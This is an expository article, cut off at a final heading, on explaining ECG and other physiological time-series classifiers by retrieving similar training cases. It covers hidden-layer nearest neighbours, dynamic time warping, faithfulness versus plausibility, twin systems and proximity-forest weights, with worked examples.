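# Explaining physiological time-series models by similar training cases, and whether those cases reveal the model's reasoning

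## What it means to explain a prediction by a similar patient

Explanation by similar cases explains a machine-learning model's prediction by showing similar examples from its training data. In medicine, these examples are recordings of other patients, such as stretches of heartbeat, brainwave or intensive-care data, that doctors have already diagnosed. The method is part of explainable artificial intelligence, a field that tries to make complex models understandable to the people who act on their outputs. Many methods in the field mark the stretch of a signal that most influenced the prediction, but even specialists may struggle to interpret that stretch, as Di Martino and Delmastro (2022) point out in *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications*. Doctors can interpret a whole earlier case more easily because their training is based on cases.

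A neural network might label one heartbeat in an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, as "ventricular ectopic". This means that the beat started in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers, instead of at the heart's natural pacemaker. Beside the beat, a screen might show five training beats with the same label and much the same shape, drawn on top of one another. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) presents an interface of this kind, which retrieves the 50 most similar training beats and draws the first five by default. One physician who tried it pointed to a pattern that all the similar beats shared and said, "It's this elevation and this space that's making it think ventricular."

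The display shows that five training beats are close to the new one under some measure of similarity, and that cardiologists labeled them ventricular. It does not show that the network called the new beat ventricular because it resembles those five, or that the feature they share decided the label. *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of the reasoning such a display implies, using pictures of animals: the model takes a picture for a cat "because similar images I saw in the past were also cat". Whether similarity helped produce the label depends on how the model works, and the display looks the same either way.

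### From a recording to a label

A physiological time series is a list of measurements in time order, usually at equal intervals. The beats in this example come from a public collection described in *MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database* (Moody and Mark, 2005). It holds 48 recordings of about half an hour each, from 47 people. Each recording has two channels, or simultaneous signals, with 360 measurements a second in each, so one channel is a list of about 648,000 numbers. Software proposed a label for every beat and two cardiologists independently corrected them, producing about 110,000 labelled beats.

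The usual kind of network needs inputs of a fixed length, so the recording has to be cut into pieces. In *ECG Heartbeat Classification*, Kachuee, Fazeli and Sarrafzadeh (2018) designed the network that the interface copies. They keep a single channel, reduce it to 125 measurements a second and split it into ten-second windows. Within each window, they rescale the values to between zero and one, find the R peaks (the tall spikes that mark the contraction of the ventricles) and take the median gap between peaks as the length of a heartbeat. For each peak, they cut out a piece 1.2 times that long, then add zeros until all the pieces are the same length. Each piece in the interface's data lasts 1.5 seconds and contains fewer than 190 numbers.

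Because the recordings are cut into beats, each training case is a single beat rather than a patient. The 110,000 beats come from 47 people, an average of more than 2,000 each, so several of the five neighbours may well belong to one person. Cutting also removes most of the surrounding rhythm. The cardiologists could look at the beats before and after when they chose a label, but the network does not receive those beats. As a result, the data contain beats that look nearly identical but have different labels.

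The interface's network outputs one number for each of four classes: normal, supraventricular ectopic (an early beat from above the ventricles), ventricular ectopic, and fusion (a blend of a normal and a ventricular beat). The numbers lie between zero and one and add up to one, so they can be read as probabilities. The label is the class with the largest number.

The network has a series of hidden layers between its input and output. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer, using weights set in training, and passes on a new list of numbers. The list that a hidden layer computes for a given input is called a representation, or embedding, of that input. Kachuee and colleagues' network ends with two layers of 32 units and then the output layer, so a beat of nearly 190 numbers reaches the output layer as 32. A difference between two beats can affect the label only if it changes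 those 32 numbers.

Each hidden layer of a network produces a representation of the input, and the researcher chooses which one to use. The interface uses the last hidden layer. Kachuee and colleagues use an earlier one, the last convolutional layer, when they reuse their network to detect heart attacks. Layers further from the output can also preserve the order of time. *Explaining deep learning for ECG using time-localized clusters* (2025) uses this property to group the moments of an ECG by the hidden activity they produce.

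### Near and far

The k-nearest-neighbour rule is the oldest way to turn similar cases into a prediction. It measures the distance from the new series to every training case, keeps the k closest and returns their most common label. With k = 1, it copies the label of the closest case, the nearest neighbour. Marcinkevičs, Kelk and colleagues (2019) apply the rule to heartbeats in *Discovery of Important Subsequences in Electrocardiogram Beats Using the Nearest Neighbour Algorithm*.

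Everything then hangs on the distance. The familiar choice is Euclidean distance, which compares the first point of one series with the first point of the other, the second with the second, and so on:

d(x, y) = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x_L − y_L)²]

For signals this has a known defect. Holder and Bagnall (2024), in *Rock the KASBA*, note that a small offset between two series of essentially the same shape produces a large distance. Dynamic time warping, which came out of speech recognition, deals with the offset by stretching and compressing time before it compares values. It fills in a grid in which the cell (i, j) holds the lowest cost of aligning the first i points of x with the first j points of y:

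D(i, j) = (xᵢ − yⱼ)² + the smallest of D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1) and D(i−1, j−1)

The grid starts with D(0, 0) = 0 and infinity in the other border cells. The last corner holds the total cost, and its square root is on the same scale as Euclidean distance. An alignment must start at the first point of both series, end at the last point of both, and never move backwards, but one point may match several.

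Series of five points are enough to show the difference. The new series, 0 4 0 0 0, has a single early peak, and we compare it with three stored series.

| Stored series | Values | Euclidean distance | Dynamic time warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same peak, two steps later | 0 0 0 4 0 | 5.66 | 0 |
| A flat line | 0 0 0 0 0 | 4 | 4 |
| A broad peak | 0 4 4 4 0 | 5.66 | 0 |

Under Euclidean distance, the nearest neighbour of the new series, which has a peak, is a flat line. The series with the delayed peak is further away because the two peaks fall at different times and both add to the distance. Warping matches the opening zero of the new series with the first three zeros of the delayed one, then peak with peak, then the remaining zeros with the final zero, so the distance between the two series is zero.

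Warping also puts the broad peak at distance zero from the narrow one, because the narrow peak's single high point may match all three high points of the broad peak. Yet breadth is one of the signs physicians look for in a ventricular beat. Marcinkevičs and colleagues mention a common restriction, a window that limits how far apart in time two matched points may lie. In this example, a window of one step separates the narrow peak from the broad one, but it also blocks the match with the delayed peak. No distance measure is right for all purposes, and choosing one means deciding which differences between patients count.

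For recordings with several channels, the software can warp each channel separately or find a single alignment for all of them. *The UEA multivariate time series classification archive, 2018* (2018) includes both versions among its standard benchmarks. For many years, one-nearest-neighbour classification with tuned warping was considered the state of the art for time series, but according to Holder and Bagnall it now serves as a baseline.

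Distance can also be measured between a network's representations of the traces instead of the raw traces. The interface represents each beat as the list of 32 numbers from the last hidden layer and measures the Euclidean distance between lists, which have no time axis to warp. The five beats on the screen are therefore close to the new one in the network's representation, but they may differ from the five a cardiologist would pick by eye.

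### Three meanings of "why"

The question "Why did the model call this beat ventricular?" can be about the steps by which the model, with its weights fixed, computed these four probabilities from this trace. A nearest-neighbour classifier finds similar training beats and counts their labels, so those beats belong in the answer. An ordinary network, once trained, computes its prediction from the new trace and its weights alone, without looking up any training beat.

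Explaining a prediction can also mean identifying which training data led the model to make it, since the model's weights depend on the beats it was trained on. The influence of a training case is the estimated change in a prediction if someone removed the case, or weighted it differently, and trained the model again. A case can closely resemble the patient's and still have little influence. About 7% of the beats in the interface's data are ventricular, or nearly 6,000 in a training set of 81,123. If someone removed one of the five shown on the screen and retrained the network, it would probably change little, because so many similar beats would remain.

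The person asking may instead want to know whether to believe the output, which depends on the patient as well as the model. The interface's network labels 98.3% of test beats correctly, but almost nine in ten beats are normal, and it labels only 70.5% of supraventricular ectopic beats correctly. A physician who sees that a beat's neighbours are split between two labels has reason to be cautious, however the network reached its answer. Conversely, a model can be wrong even when its computation is fully transparent. User studies can test whether physicians use such displays well.

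A complete answer to one of these questions can still leave the person who asked it unsatisfied. Marcinkevičs and colleagues use a plain nearest-neighbour classifier, so they know which training beat supplied the label, but they also want to know which part of the beat decided the match.

### Faithful or merely convincing

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two properties that researchers often conflate: faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the output, and plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to its reader. They imagine a text system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the sensible-looking explanations accompany the correct answers, even though the highlighting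 is unrelated to how the model reached them.

A program could easily take an ECG network's label and present the best-looking training beat with that label as an explanation. The explanation would be just as persuasive when the label was wrong. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation can deceive users into believing that a model follows a rationale it does not follow.

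Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, since any explanation simplifies and so loses something. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts that view and adds that any test of an explanation must be one the explanation could fail.

How faithful a similar case can be depends partly on whether it helped make the prediction or was found afterwards. A post hoc explanation comes from a procedure that runs after the prediction and took no part in making it. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) formally defines such a procedure for nearest neighbours, which works with any prediction function. It stores a set of instances and uses a distance between inputs to return one close to the new input. The prediction function doesn't affect that choice, so the same beat would be returned even if a coin toss replaced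 the network. Measuring distance in the network's representation partly answers this objection, because the network produces the 32 numbers being compared.

With a built-in explanation, the model uses the cases to make its decision. The k-nearest-neighbour rule is the standard example, though *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) notes that a person can no longer follow the calculation when k is very large or the features or distances are complicated. Jacovi and Goldberg are more cautious and treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs proof. They cite attention, a mechanism that weights parts of the input, which researchers had regarded as interpretable by design until later work cast doubt on that view.

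The network behind the ECG interface has its own output layer, and neighbours shown alongside that layer's label are only a post hoc explanation. In the trial with physicians, however, the interface showed the majority label among the 50 neighbours, so those neighbours were part of the decision. The default view displayed only five of them, a tenth of the votes, and the vote does not explain how the network computed the 32 numbers used to select the neighbours.

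There are four views of what the five beats explain. One is that a patient's nearest neighbours in the model's own representation show how the model processes the patient's data, because they reveal which differences between patients it keeps and which it discards. A stricter view is that cases can explain an output only if the model produces it by comparing cases. A third is that the explaining cases are the ones that shaped the model in training, whether or not they resemble the patient. The fourth and most modest view is that similar cases help a clinician judge a prediction without showing how the model made it.

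## The view that neighbours in the model's own representation show how it sees a patient

On this view, a neural network "sees" two patients as similar when their recordings produce similar numbers in its hidden layers. Training adjusts the weights in all the layers together until the output layer produces the right labels. Because the output layer receives only the last hidden layer's numbers, beats that need different labels must have different numbers there. Differences that have no bearing on the label, such as a little noise from a loose electrode, often shrink on the way through the network because training does not reward keeping them. Two beats that are close together in the last hidden layer are therefore similar by a standard the network acquired in learning to diagnose, though a cardiologist might not consider them similar.

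Some algebra supports this. For each class, the output layer multiplies every hidden number by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₃₂h₃₂ + b

Take two beats with hidden lists h and h′. The constant cancels when we subtract one score from the other, and the gap between the scores cannot exceed the Euclidean distance between the lists multiplied by the length of the weight vector, ‖w‖ (the square root of the sum of the squared weights):

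|score − score′| ≤ ‖w‖ × d(h, h′)

Two beats with identical lists must get identical scores, and two with very similar lists must get very similar scores. Similarity between raw traces is not a useful guarantee of similar scores, because the layers in between can magnify a tiny difference.

*Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023), a survey of explanation by real examples, holds that the measure of similarity must take the model into account if the aim is to explain the model, and gives distance in a hidden layer as one way to do this. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) gives an earlier example from outside medicine, in which the researchers behind word2vec, a network that turns words into lists of numbers, listed the nearest neighbours of various words to find out which relationships the network had learned.

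### Pneumonia patients and decision trees

The idea came from medicine. Caruana and colleagues (1999), in *Case-Based Explanation of Non-Case-Based Learning Methods*, had a network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die and wanted to explain its predictions to doctors. According to *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019), their method compares the hidden layer's activations (the numbers its units compute) for the new patient with those for every training patient, and returns the patients whose activations are closest by Euclidean distance. Caruana (2017) was still raising the concern behind the method in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, warning that very accurate models can be dangerous in health care as long as nobody understands them.

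The 1999 paper also sketched a version for decision trees. A decision tree puts each patient through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the heart rate is above 120, until the patient reaches an end point, or leaf. All the patients in a leaf follow the same path and get the same prediction. The tree therefore groups similar patients without anyone having to choose a distance measure.

A network has no leaves, so someone has to choose a layer and a formula for comparing its activations. In *Explaining Probabilistic Fault Diagnosis and Classification using Case-based Reasoning*, Olsson, Gillblad and colleagues object that a leaf naturally contains similar cases, whereas the difference between two sets of activations has no well-defined theoretical meaning as a measure of similarity. In their own work on faults in steel plates, they call two cases similar if the model gives each class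 close to the same probability in both. This ties similarity firmly to the output, but it can ignore differences between the inputs. If a network gives two heartbeats a 99% probability of being ventricular and spreads the rest over the other classes in the same way, the method treats them as identical, however different their traces are. The neighbours then add little information beyond the label. A hidden layer retains more about the patient but is less closely tied to the label.

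The 1999 paper doesn't settle whether the looser link is good enough. Keane and Kenny note that it has no detailed results and no user trials, though later reviews regularly cite it as the standard work on explaining networks with cases.

### Retrieval in the ECG interface

Suresh and colleagues, in *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, use the 1999 method for the heartbeat display. It takes five steps:

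1. Choose a hidden layer. They take the last one, which gives 32 numbers per beat.
2. Run every training case through the trained network and store that layer's numbers. With 81,123 training beats, this makes a table of about 2.6 million numbers. The weights no longer change, so one pass is enough.
3. Run the new beat through the network and read off the same 32 numbers.
4. Compute the Euclidean distance from the new list to each of the 81,123 stored lists, and sort the training beats from nearest to farthest.
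5. Show the top k, here 50, with their original traces and labels.

The labels in the last step come from the cardiologists. The network can label the same beats differently, and the display doesn't show the network's labels.

The mix of classes in the data affects how much we can learn from a neighbourhood. The shares and accuracies below come from Suresh and colleagues, and the middle column is each share multiplied by 50.

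| Class | Share of beats | Expected among 50 beats drawn at random | Network's accuracy on test beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 89.3% | 44.7 | 99.6% |
| Supraventricular ectopic | 2.7% | 1.4 | 70.5% |
| Ventricular ectopic | 7.1% | 3.6 | 95.7% |
| Fusion | 0.8% | 0.4 | 70.4% |

Chance alone would produce 45 normal neighbours out of 50, but 30 supraventricular neighbours is more than twenty times the number expected by chance. The hidden layer must therefore place supraventricular beats close together. The table also shows where this grouping is incomplete. By these figures, nearly half of the network's errors on the 20,284 test beats involve supraventricular beats, which make up less than 3% of the data.

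One of the interface's examples falls in this difficult region. The new beat has 30 supraventricular neighbours and 20 normal ones. Most of the 15 nearest look like the new beat, including three that the cardiologists labelled normal. Farther down the ranking, the normal neighbours have a higher T wave, the bump that marks the ventricles' recovery. From these neighbours, a physician could conclude that the network is split between two labels partly because the new beat's T wave is ambiguous, which they couldn't infer from a probability of 60% alone.

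That conclusion is still a guess, since the two groups may also differ in ways that users don't notice. Suresh and colleagues therefore let users edit the beat and look up its neighbours again. Narrowness is one sign of a supraventricular beat, and when a narrow one was stretched, more normal beats appeared among its neighbours. In a version they built for sketches, erasing the inner rings of a drawn onion changed almost all its neighbours to blueberries. These edits are the best support for the view in their work because they show that the representation changes with a single feature of the input, which a static list of neighbours cannot show.

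*Opening the black box of machine learning in radiology* describes another warning sign besides mixed labels. If the new case lies far from every annotated case, the training was insufficient for patients like this one.

The ECG interface ranks neighbours by distance but doesn't show the distances, so it can't directly show that a trace lies in an empty region. Its designers tried including the distances, but a Euclidean distance between lists of 32 numbers means nothing to a physician, and the dots for different neighbours overlapped. There are always 50 nearest neighbours, even for a trace unlike anything in the training data, so the user has to notice the problem from the overlaid traces, which look messy when the neighbours have little in common. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that a messy overlay may mean either that the training data contain few beats like this one or that the network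 learned the wrong features and so placed unrelated beats together.

### Another layer, another set of neighbours

Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020), in *How Can I Explain This to You?*, apply the same idea at a different point in the network. They surveyed which explanations people prefer, and wrote a library called ExMatchina for the survey because they could find no open software for explanation by example. One of the survey's tasks is to classify beats from the same MIT-BIH recordings into five classes.

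ExMatchina compares activations just after the last convolutional layer. A convolutional layer slides small filters along the trace and records how strongly each one responds at each position, so its output still reflects where in the beat a pattern occurred. Later layers combine these responses into a shorter list. ExMatchina also replaces Euclidean distance with cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

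The result is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, regardless of their magnitude. For example, if every activation for one beat is half the corresponding activation for another, the result is still 1.

The network processes this representation through further layers before producing the label, and those layers can magnify some differences and discard others. So the inequality for the last hidden layer does not apply here without modification. ExMatchina's neighbours show which patterns the convolutional layers extracted from the beat, but they are weaker evidence of how the network used those patterns.

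Jeyakumar and colleagues chose this layer for two reasons. They wanted to use the same layer for every method in their comparison that needs access to one, and they had observed that the last convolutional layers generally gave the best explanations. The second reason is a little worrying because, unless they had some measure of "best", it may mean only that the examples looked convincing, which is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

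Other researchers combine several layers rather than using one. *Explaining deep learning for ECG using time-localized clusters* stretches the activations of the last three layers to a common length and joins them before grouping the moments of the trace. Stano, Benesova and Marták (2020), in *Explaining Predictions of Deep Neural Classifier via Activation Analysis*, work with medical scans and use units from several chosen layers. For each unit, they fit two bell curves to its activations on training images of a given class. They encode an image as a string of ones and zeros that records which curves its activations fall under. The distance between two images is the number of places where their strings differ, and the nearest images in a stored atlas serve as the explanation.

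The same network can therefore produce several different lists of neighbours for one patient. Defenders of the view can fairly reply that each list is correct about its own stage of the computation. But someone still chose which layer to treat as "the model's own representation", and whoever presents the explanation should say which layer they used.

A representation that groups patients by diagnosis doesn't settle much either. *A novel approach to classification of ECG arrhythmia types with latent ODEs* (2025) compresses ECG traces from the MIT-BIH collection into 45 numbers, using a model trained to reconstruct the trace. On a two-dimensional map of those numbers, beats with similar labels cluster together. Beats of one class tend to have similar shapes, so even a model trained for reconstruction can place them near each other. Fifty neighbours labelled "ventricular" are therefore weak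 evidence about how a classifier reached the same label.

### When the nearest case gets the opposite label

The nearest case in the hidden layer can also be the wrong one. For example, a network's last hidden layer might have only two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and its output might be positive whenever h₁ exceeds 0.7, regardless of h₂. A real network with several classes could easily have a hidden number that doesn't affect the output of interest, because a number that helps to separate fusion beats from normal ones may have little or no weight in the score for ventricular beats.

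A new patient has the hidden numbers (1, 0), so the output is positive. The training data contain two cases:

| | Hidden numbers | Network's output | Euclidean distance from the new patient | Cosine similarity to the new patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | (1, 0.9) | Positive | 0.9 | 0.74 |
| Case B | (0.4, 0) | Negative | 0.6 | 1 |

Case B is the nearest neighbour, but the network gives it the opposite output to the new patient's. Case A has exactly the same h₁ as the patient, and only h₁ affects the output, but A is farther away because its h₂ differs. Cosine similarity is even more misleading, because B's list points in the same direction as the patient's and so gets a perfect score.

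All of this is consistent with the inequality. The weights here are 1 for h₁ and 0 for h₂, so ‖w‖ is 1. The gap in scores is 0 for A and 0.6 for B, and neither gap exceeds the distance. The inequality sets only an upper limit on how much two scores can differ, so a distant case can still have exactly the same score.

A physician might never notice the mismatch. Suppose the doctors who annotated the data diagnosed B as positive, but the network classifies it as negative. The screen would show a positive prediction next to a neighbour labelled positive, and the two would seem to confirm each other.

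### Weighting by contribution

Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, propose a remedy called a twin system, which pairs a network with a nearest-neighbour program that uses the same training data. The network makes the prediction, and the program finds cases to explain it, using information from the network about which features mattered. If the network predicts a house's price mainly from its location, for instance, the program should look for houses in similar locations and give less weight to floor area. In their survey, Keane and Kenny went through 1,102 search results and found only 34 papers on true twin systems, describing 21 different ones.

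Much of the earlier work weighted the inputs in the search for neighbours. A Korean group set each input to zero in turn, measured how far the network's prediction moved, and gave the largest weights to the inputs that moved it most. This method uses the same weights for every patient. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, calculated separate weights for each new case. They made many slightly altered copies of the case, ran them through the network and fitted a simple weighted sum to the results. They then used the weights from that sum to compare the case with possible neighbours.

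Kenny and Keane instead compare contributions. For a layer that feeds straight into the output, the contribution of each hidden number is the number multiplied by its weight in the score:

cᵢ = wᵢ × hᵢ

The twin calculates these products for the new patient and every training case, then measures the distances between the new patient's list of products and each training case's list. In the example, the weights are 1 and 0. The products are (1, 0) for the new patient, (1, 0) for case A and (0.4, 0) for case B. A is now at distance 0 and B at 0.6, so the nearest neighbour is A, which the network also classifies as positive.

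The ECG interface uses the last hidden layer, so this change would need one multiplication per hidden number. ExMatchina uses an earlier layer, where the contributions have to be estimated because other layers lie between it and the output. Kenny and Keane get their best results with DeepLIFT, which works backwards from the output and divides it among earlier units according to how far each one's activation differs from a reference level. Preparing 60,000 images with 1,000 hidden numbers each took a little under two hours on a laptop, and each new image then took less than half a minute.

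In their tests, weighted neighbours matched the network's predictions more often than unweighted ones. They also give an example in which a network mistakes a handwritten 6 for a 0. The three nearest training images all look like a 6 but are labelled 0. These neighbours are far more useful than a probability for understanding the error, because they suggest a specific problem in the training data that a person could check.

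### What the weighting leaves out

Even with weighted distances, a patient's nearest neighbour can be on the opposite side of the threshold. Suppose the new patient has h₁ = 0.75, just enough for a positive output. A training case with h₁ = 0.65 is 0.10 away and negative, while one with h₁ = 0.95 is 0.20 away and positive. The negative case is nearer, whatever the weight on h₂. It may well be the more informative neighbour, since it shows how close the decision was, but it doesn't explain why the output was positive.

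Kenny and Keane's method reduces this problem in networks that have a separate output for each class. It multiplies each case's hidden numbers by the weights of the class the network predicts. Two beats with almost the same hidden numbers can then end up far apart if the network labels them differently. This makes the neighbours agree with the network more often, but partly because the network's label is built into the distance.

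The repair also gives up something that made the view attractive, because weighted neighbours reflect only what counted towards the output and leave out whatever else the layer records about a patient. Case A is at distance 0 from the new patient although its h₂ is 0.9 and the patient's is 0. If h₂ reflects, say, the width of the beat, a physician may see two different traces and wonder why the screen presents them as a perfect match. Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, warn that users may not see why a retrieved case is relevant.

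Some medical systems also use information from outside the network to find similar cases. *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment* finds the ten nearest participants in a space that combines the network's relevance scores, which estimate how much each part of the input contributed, with measurements of brain volume and cortical thickness. It then shows how those participants' cognitive scores changed at follow-up visits over up to six years. A doctor may find this more valuable than the prediction itself. But a participant may be close because of the network's processing or because of the anatomy, and the list doesn't show which.

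Weighting also doesn't explain the hidden numbers. We know that the patient and case A match on h₁, and that h₁ decided the output, but we don't know what in the patient's trace made h₁ equal to 1. It could be a wide beat, a missing wave or an artefact of the recording equipment. Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, try to solve this problem for photographs by linking parts of the new image to parts of the training images.

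Kenny and Keane themselves consider twin systems closer to justification, which gives evidence for an output, than to transparency, which describes how the system reached it. The search for neighbours, weighted or not, begins only after the network has returned its output.

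## Models whose output is a vote of training cases

A nearest-neighbour classifier must find similar cases before it can produce an output. It is therefore the clearest example for the view that cases explain a decision only if the model made it by comparing cases.

Suppose a k-nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 5 compares a new heartbeat with every training beat using dynamic time warping. Three of the five closest beats are labelled ventricular and two are labelled normal, so the classifier outputs ventricular. The vote determines the output directly, without a hidden layer, and anyone can recount it by hand.

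It is also easy to check whether a particular beat mattered. Deleting the nearest beat from the training data brings the sixth-nearest into the vote, and if the sixth-nearest is normal, the output changes to normal. The same check on a neural network would require retraining it.

When k = 5, the explanation is all five neighbouring beats. The other beats can outvote the nearest one, and a screen that showed only the nearest beat would then mislead the user. This can't happen when k = 1, because the output is always the nearest beat's label.

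A full account of the vote must also include the rule for breaking ties. For instance, dynamic time warping can put a narrow early peak at distance zero from both a delayed peak and a broad one. If the delayed peak is normal and the broad peak ventricular, a classifier with k = 1 has two equally near neighbours with different labels. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) defines a classifier with a positive and a negative class and settles such ties in favour of the positive class. If ventricular were the positive class, this rule would label the narrow peak ventricular.

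### What the neighbours leave open

If a physician asks why the classifier uses this distance and not another, the usual answer is that it made fewer errors. Lucas, Shifaz and colleagues (2018) explain in *Proximity Forest* that researchers usually tune a time-series distance on the training data instead of using its default settings. In one common procedure, the software tries each setting, classifies every training case by the nearest of the other cases, and keeps the setting that produces the fewest mistakes. For dynamic time warping, the setting is the width of the time window within which points can be matched.

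So if the classifier ignores a delay of two steps but not one of ten, the reason may be only that this window worked best on the training set, not anything physiological. Choosing the window this way also means that every training case influenced the distance measure, including cases that never appear among the patient's neighbours.

The physician may also ask which part of the signal made the cases close to the new beat. The warping distance is a sum over matched points, so software could divide it among the new beat's points and show where the nearest normal beat fits worse than the nearest ventricular one. This breakdown would describe only those two alignments, so it would not show the effect of changing the beat, which would also change the alignments and perhaps the neighbours.

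Marcinkevičs and colleagues test such changes directly by deleting stretches of a beat, classifying what remains, and looking for the shortest stretch whose removal changes the label. They tried this on 16 beats from healthy people and patients with arrhythmogenic right ventricular dysplasia, a rare heart disease that often turns the T wave upside down. The important points lay around the T wave in almost all the healthy beats, but the method produced no clear pattern in some of the diseased beats.

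Barceló and colleagues argue more generally that it is too simple to call nearest-neighbour classifiers "self-interpretable". A neighbour may have hundreds or thousands of features, and the reader can't tell which ones counted. They study two kinds of explanation that name features:

- A counterfactual is an altered input that gets the other label, preferably one as close as possible to the original.
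- A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that guarantees the label, whatever values the remaining features take.

In one example, a nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 1 correctly labels a handwritten 4. Changing 13 of the image's 784 pixels is enough to change the label to 9, and those pixels lie where the structures of the two digits differ. The nearest neighbour, another handwritten 4, would not have identified these pixels by itself.

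These explanations can be hard to compute even though the classifier is simple. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard for all the distances Barceló and colleagues consider, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Finding the closest counterfactual can be done efficiently under Euclidean distance when k is fixed, but it becomes NP-hard if the distance adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones. In practice, their software needed less than two minutes for data with hundreds of features and thousands of cases. Their proofs don't cover dynamic time warping.

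### Trees that branch on resemblance

Searching every training case is slow. A beat in the ECG interface's data has nearly 190 points, so one warping grid has about 35,000 cells. Comparing a new beat with all 81,123 training beats means filling in nearly three billion cells. Shortcuts reduce the work, but it still grows with the size of the training set.

Lucas and colleagues designed the proximity forest to avoid the full search while still classifying by similarity. An ordinary decision tree uses yes-or-no tests, which work badly on raw signals because the same wave may arrive slightly earlier in one patient than in another. A proximity tree instead compares the whole series with a few training cases, called exemplars, and sends it down the branch of the exemplar it most resembles.

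The software builds each tree as follows:

1. At each node, it picks one exemplar at random from each class present there, and picks a distance at random from a list of 11, which includes Euclidean distance and several forms of warping.
2. It sends every training case at the node to the nearest exemplar.
3. It repeats this for several random choices, by default five, and keeps the one that best separates the labels.
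4. It treats each branch in the same way, and ends in a leaf once all the cases at a node have the same label.

A new beat starts at the top of the tree, takes the branch with the nearest exemplar at each node, and receives the label of the leaf it reaches. The forest usually has 100 trees, and its output is the label that most of them return. The random choices make the trees differ, so their errors partly cancel out.

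If every node split its beats in half, a new beat would pass through about 16 nodes in a tree built from 81,123 beats. With at most four exemplars per node, 100 trees would need about 6,500 comparisons, roughly a twelfth of the 81,123 in a full search.

Training cases used as exemplars determine the new beat's path through the tree, and the training cases in its final leaf supply its label. An exemplar used to route the beat may end up in a different leaf, because the two can take different branches at a later node.

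### From leaves to weights

Each tree votes according to the training cases in one leaf, and the trees' votes are combined into the final vote. In *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities*, Rhodes, Cutler and Moon (2022) worked out how to divide the final vote among those cases for ordinary random forests, and called the resulting weights RF-GAP. Shaw, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *Forest Proximities for Time Series*, extended the method to proximity forests as PF-GAP.

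Both depend on bootstrap sampling. To train each tree, the software draws as many cases as there are in the training set, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some cases therefore appear several times, and about 37% don't appear at all. The cases that appear are "in-bag" for that tree, and the rest are "out-of-bag". The forest's out-of-bag prediction for a training case uses only the trees trained without it.

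The weight of training case j in the prediction for case i is its proximity:

p(i, j) = (1 / |Sᵢ|) × Σ [ cⱼ(t) × I(j ∈ Jᵢ(t)) / |Mᵢ(t)| ], summed over all trees t in Sᵢ

- Sᵢ is the set of trees for which i is out-of-bag, and |Sᵢ| is the number of such trees.
- Jᵢ(t) is the set of in-bag cases that share a leaf with i in tree t.
- I(j ∈ Jᵢ(t)) is 1 if j is one of those cases and 0 if it isn't.
- cⱼ(t) is the number of times j appears in the bootstrap sample for tree t.
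- Mᵢ(t) contains the same cases as Jᵢ(t) with their repeats, and |Mᵢ(t)| is its size.

Each tree divides one vote equally among the in-bag entries in the leaf, and the formula averages these votes over the trees.

The weights for one prediction add up to 1. If all the cases in a leaf have the same label, the tree's whole vote goes to that label, however many cases the leaf holds. The total weight of the ventricular cases therefore equals the fraction of trees that vote ventricular. Rhodes and colleagues use this to prove that a vote weighted by the proximities reproduces the forest's out-of-bag prediction. According to Shaw and colleagues, the result also holds for proximity forests because it depends only on the structure of the trees.

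### A top case with the wrong label

As an example of what the weights mean, a new beat passes through a forest of three trees and reaches leaves that hold the training beats {A, B}, {D, E} and {C}. Each beat appears once in its tree's bootstrap sample. C is normal, and the other four are ventricular.

| Training beat | Label | Share of its tree's vote | Weight in the forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ventricular | 1/2 | 1/6 |
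| B | Ventricular | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| D | Ventricular | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| E | Ventricular | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| C | Normal | 1 | 1/3 |

The ventricular beats have a total weight of 4/6, so the output is ventricular. But C, a normal beat, has the largest single weight, twice that of any other beat. A screen that showed only the top case would therefore display the strongest evidence against the ventricular prediction.

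A tree keeps splitting until all the cases in each leaf have the same label, so an unusual or mislabelled beat can end up alone in a leaf and receive that tree's entire vote. Typical beats may share a leaf with hundreds of others, and each receives very little. Ranking cases by weight can therefore put unusual ones at the top. It would be safer to show the total weight for each label first, and then examples with each label.

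The weights also don't show how the beat reached its leaves. An exemplar that helped route the beat through a tree gets no weight from that tree if the exemplar itself ended up in a different leaf. A full explanation would list the exemplars and the distance at every node, which is 1,600 steps for 100 trees with 16 nodes on each path. Each step is easy to understand, but nobody could take in all of them at a bedside.

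### When the weights match the forest

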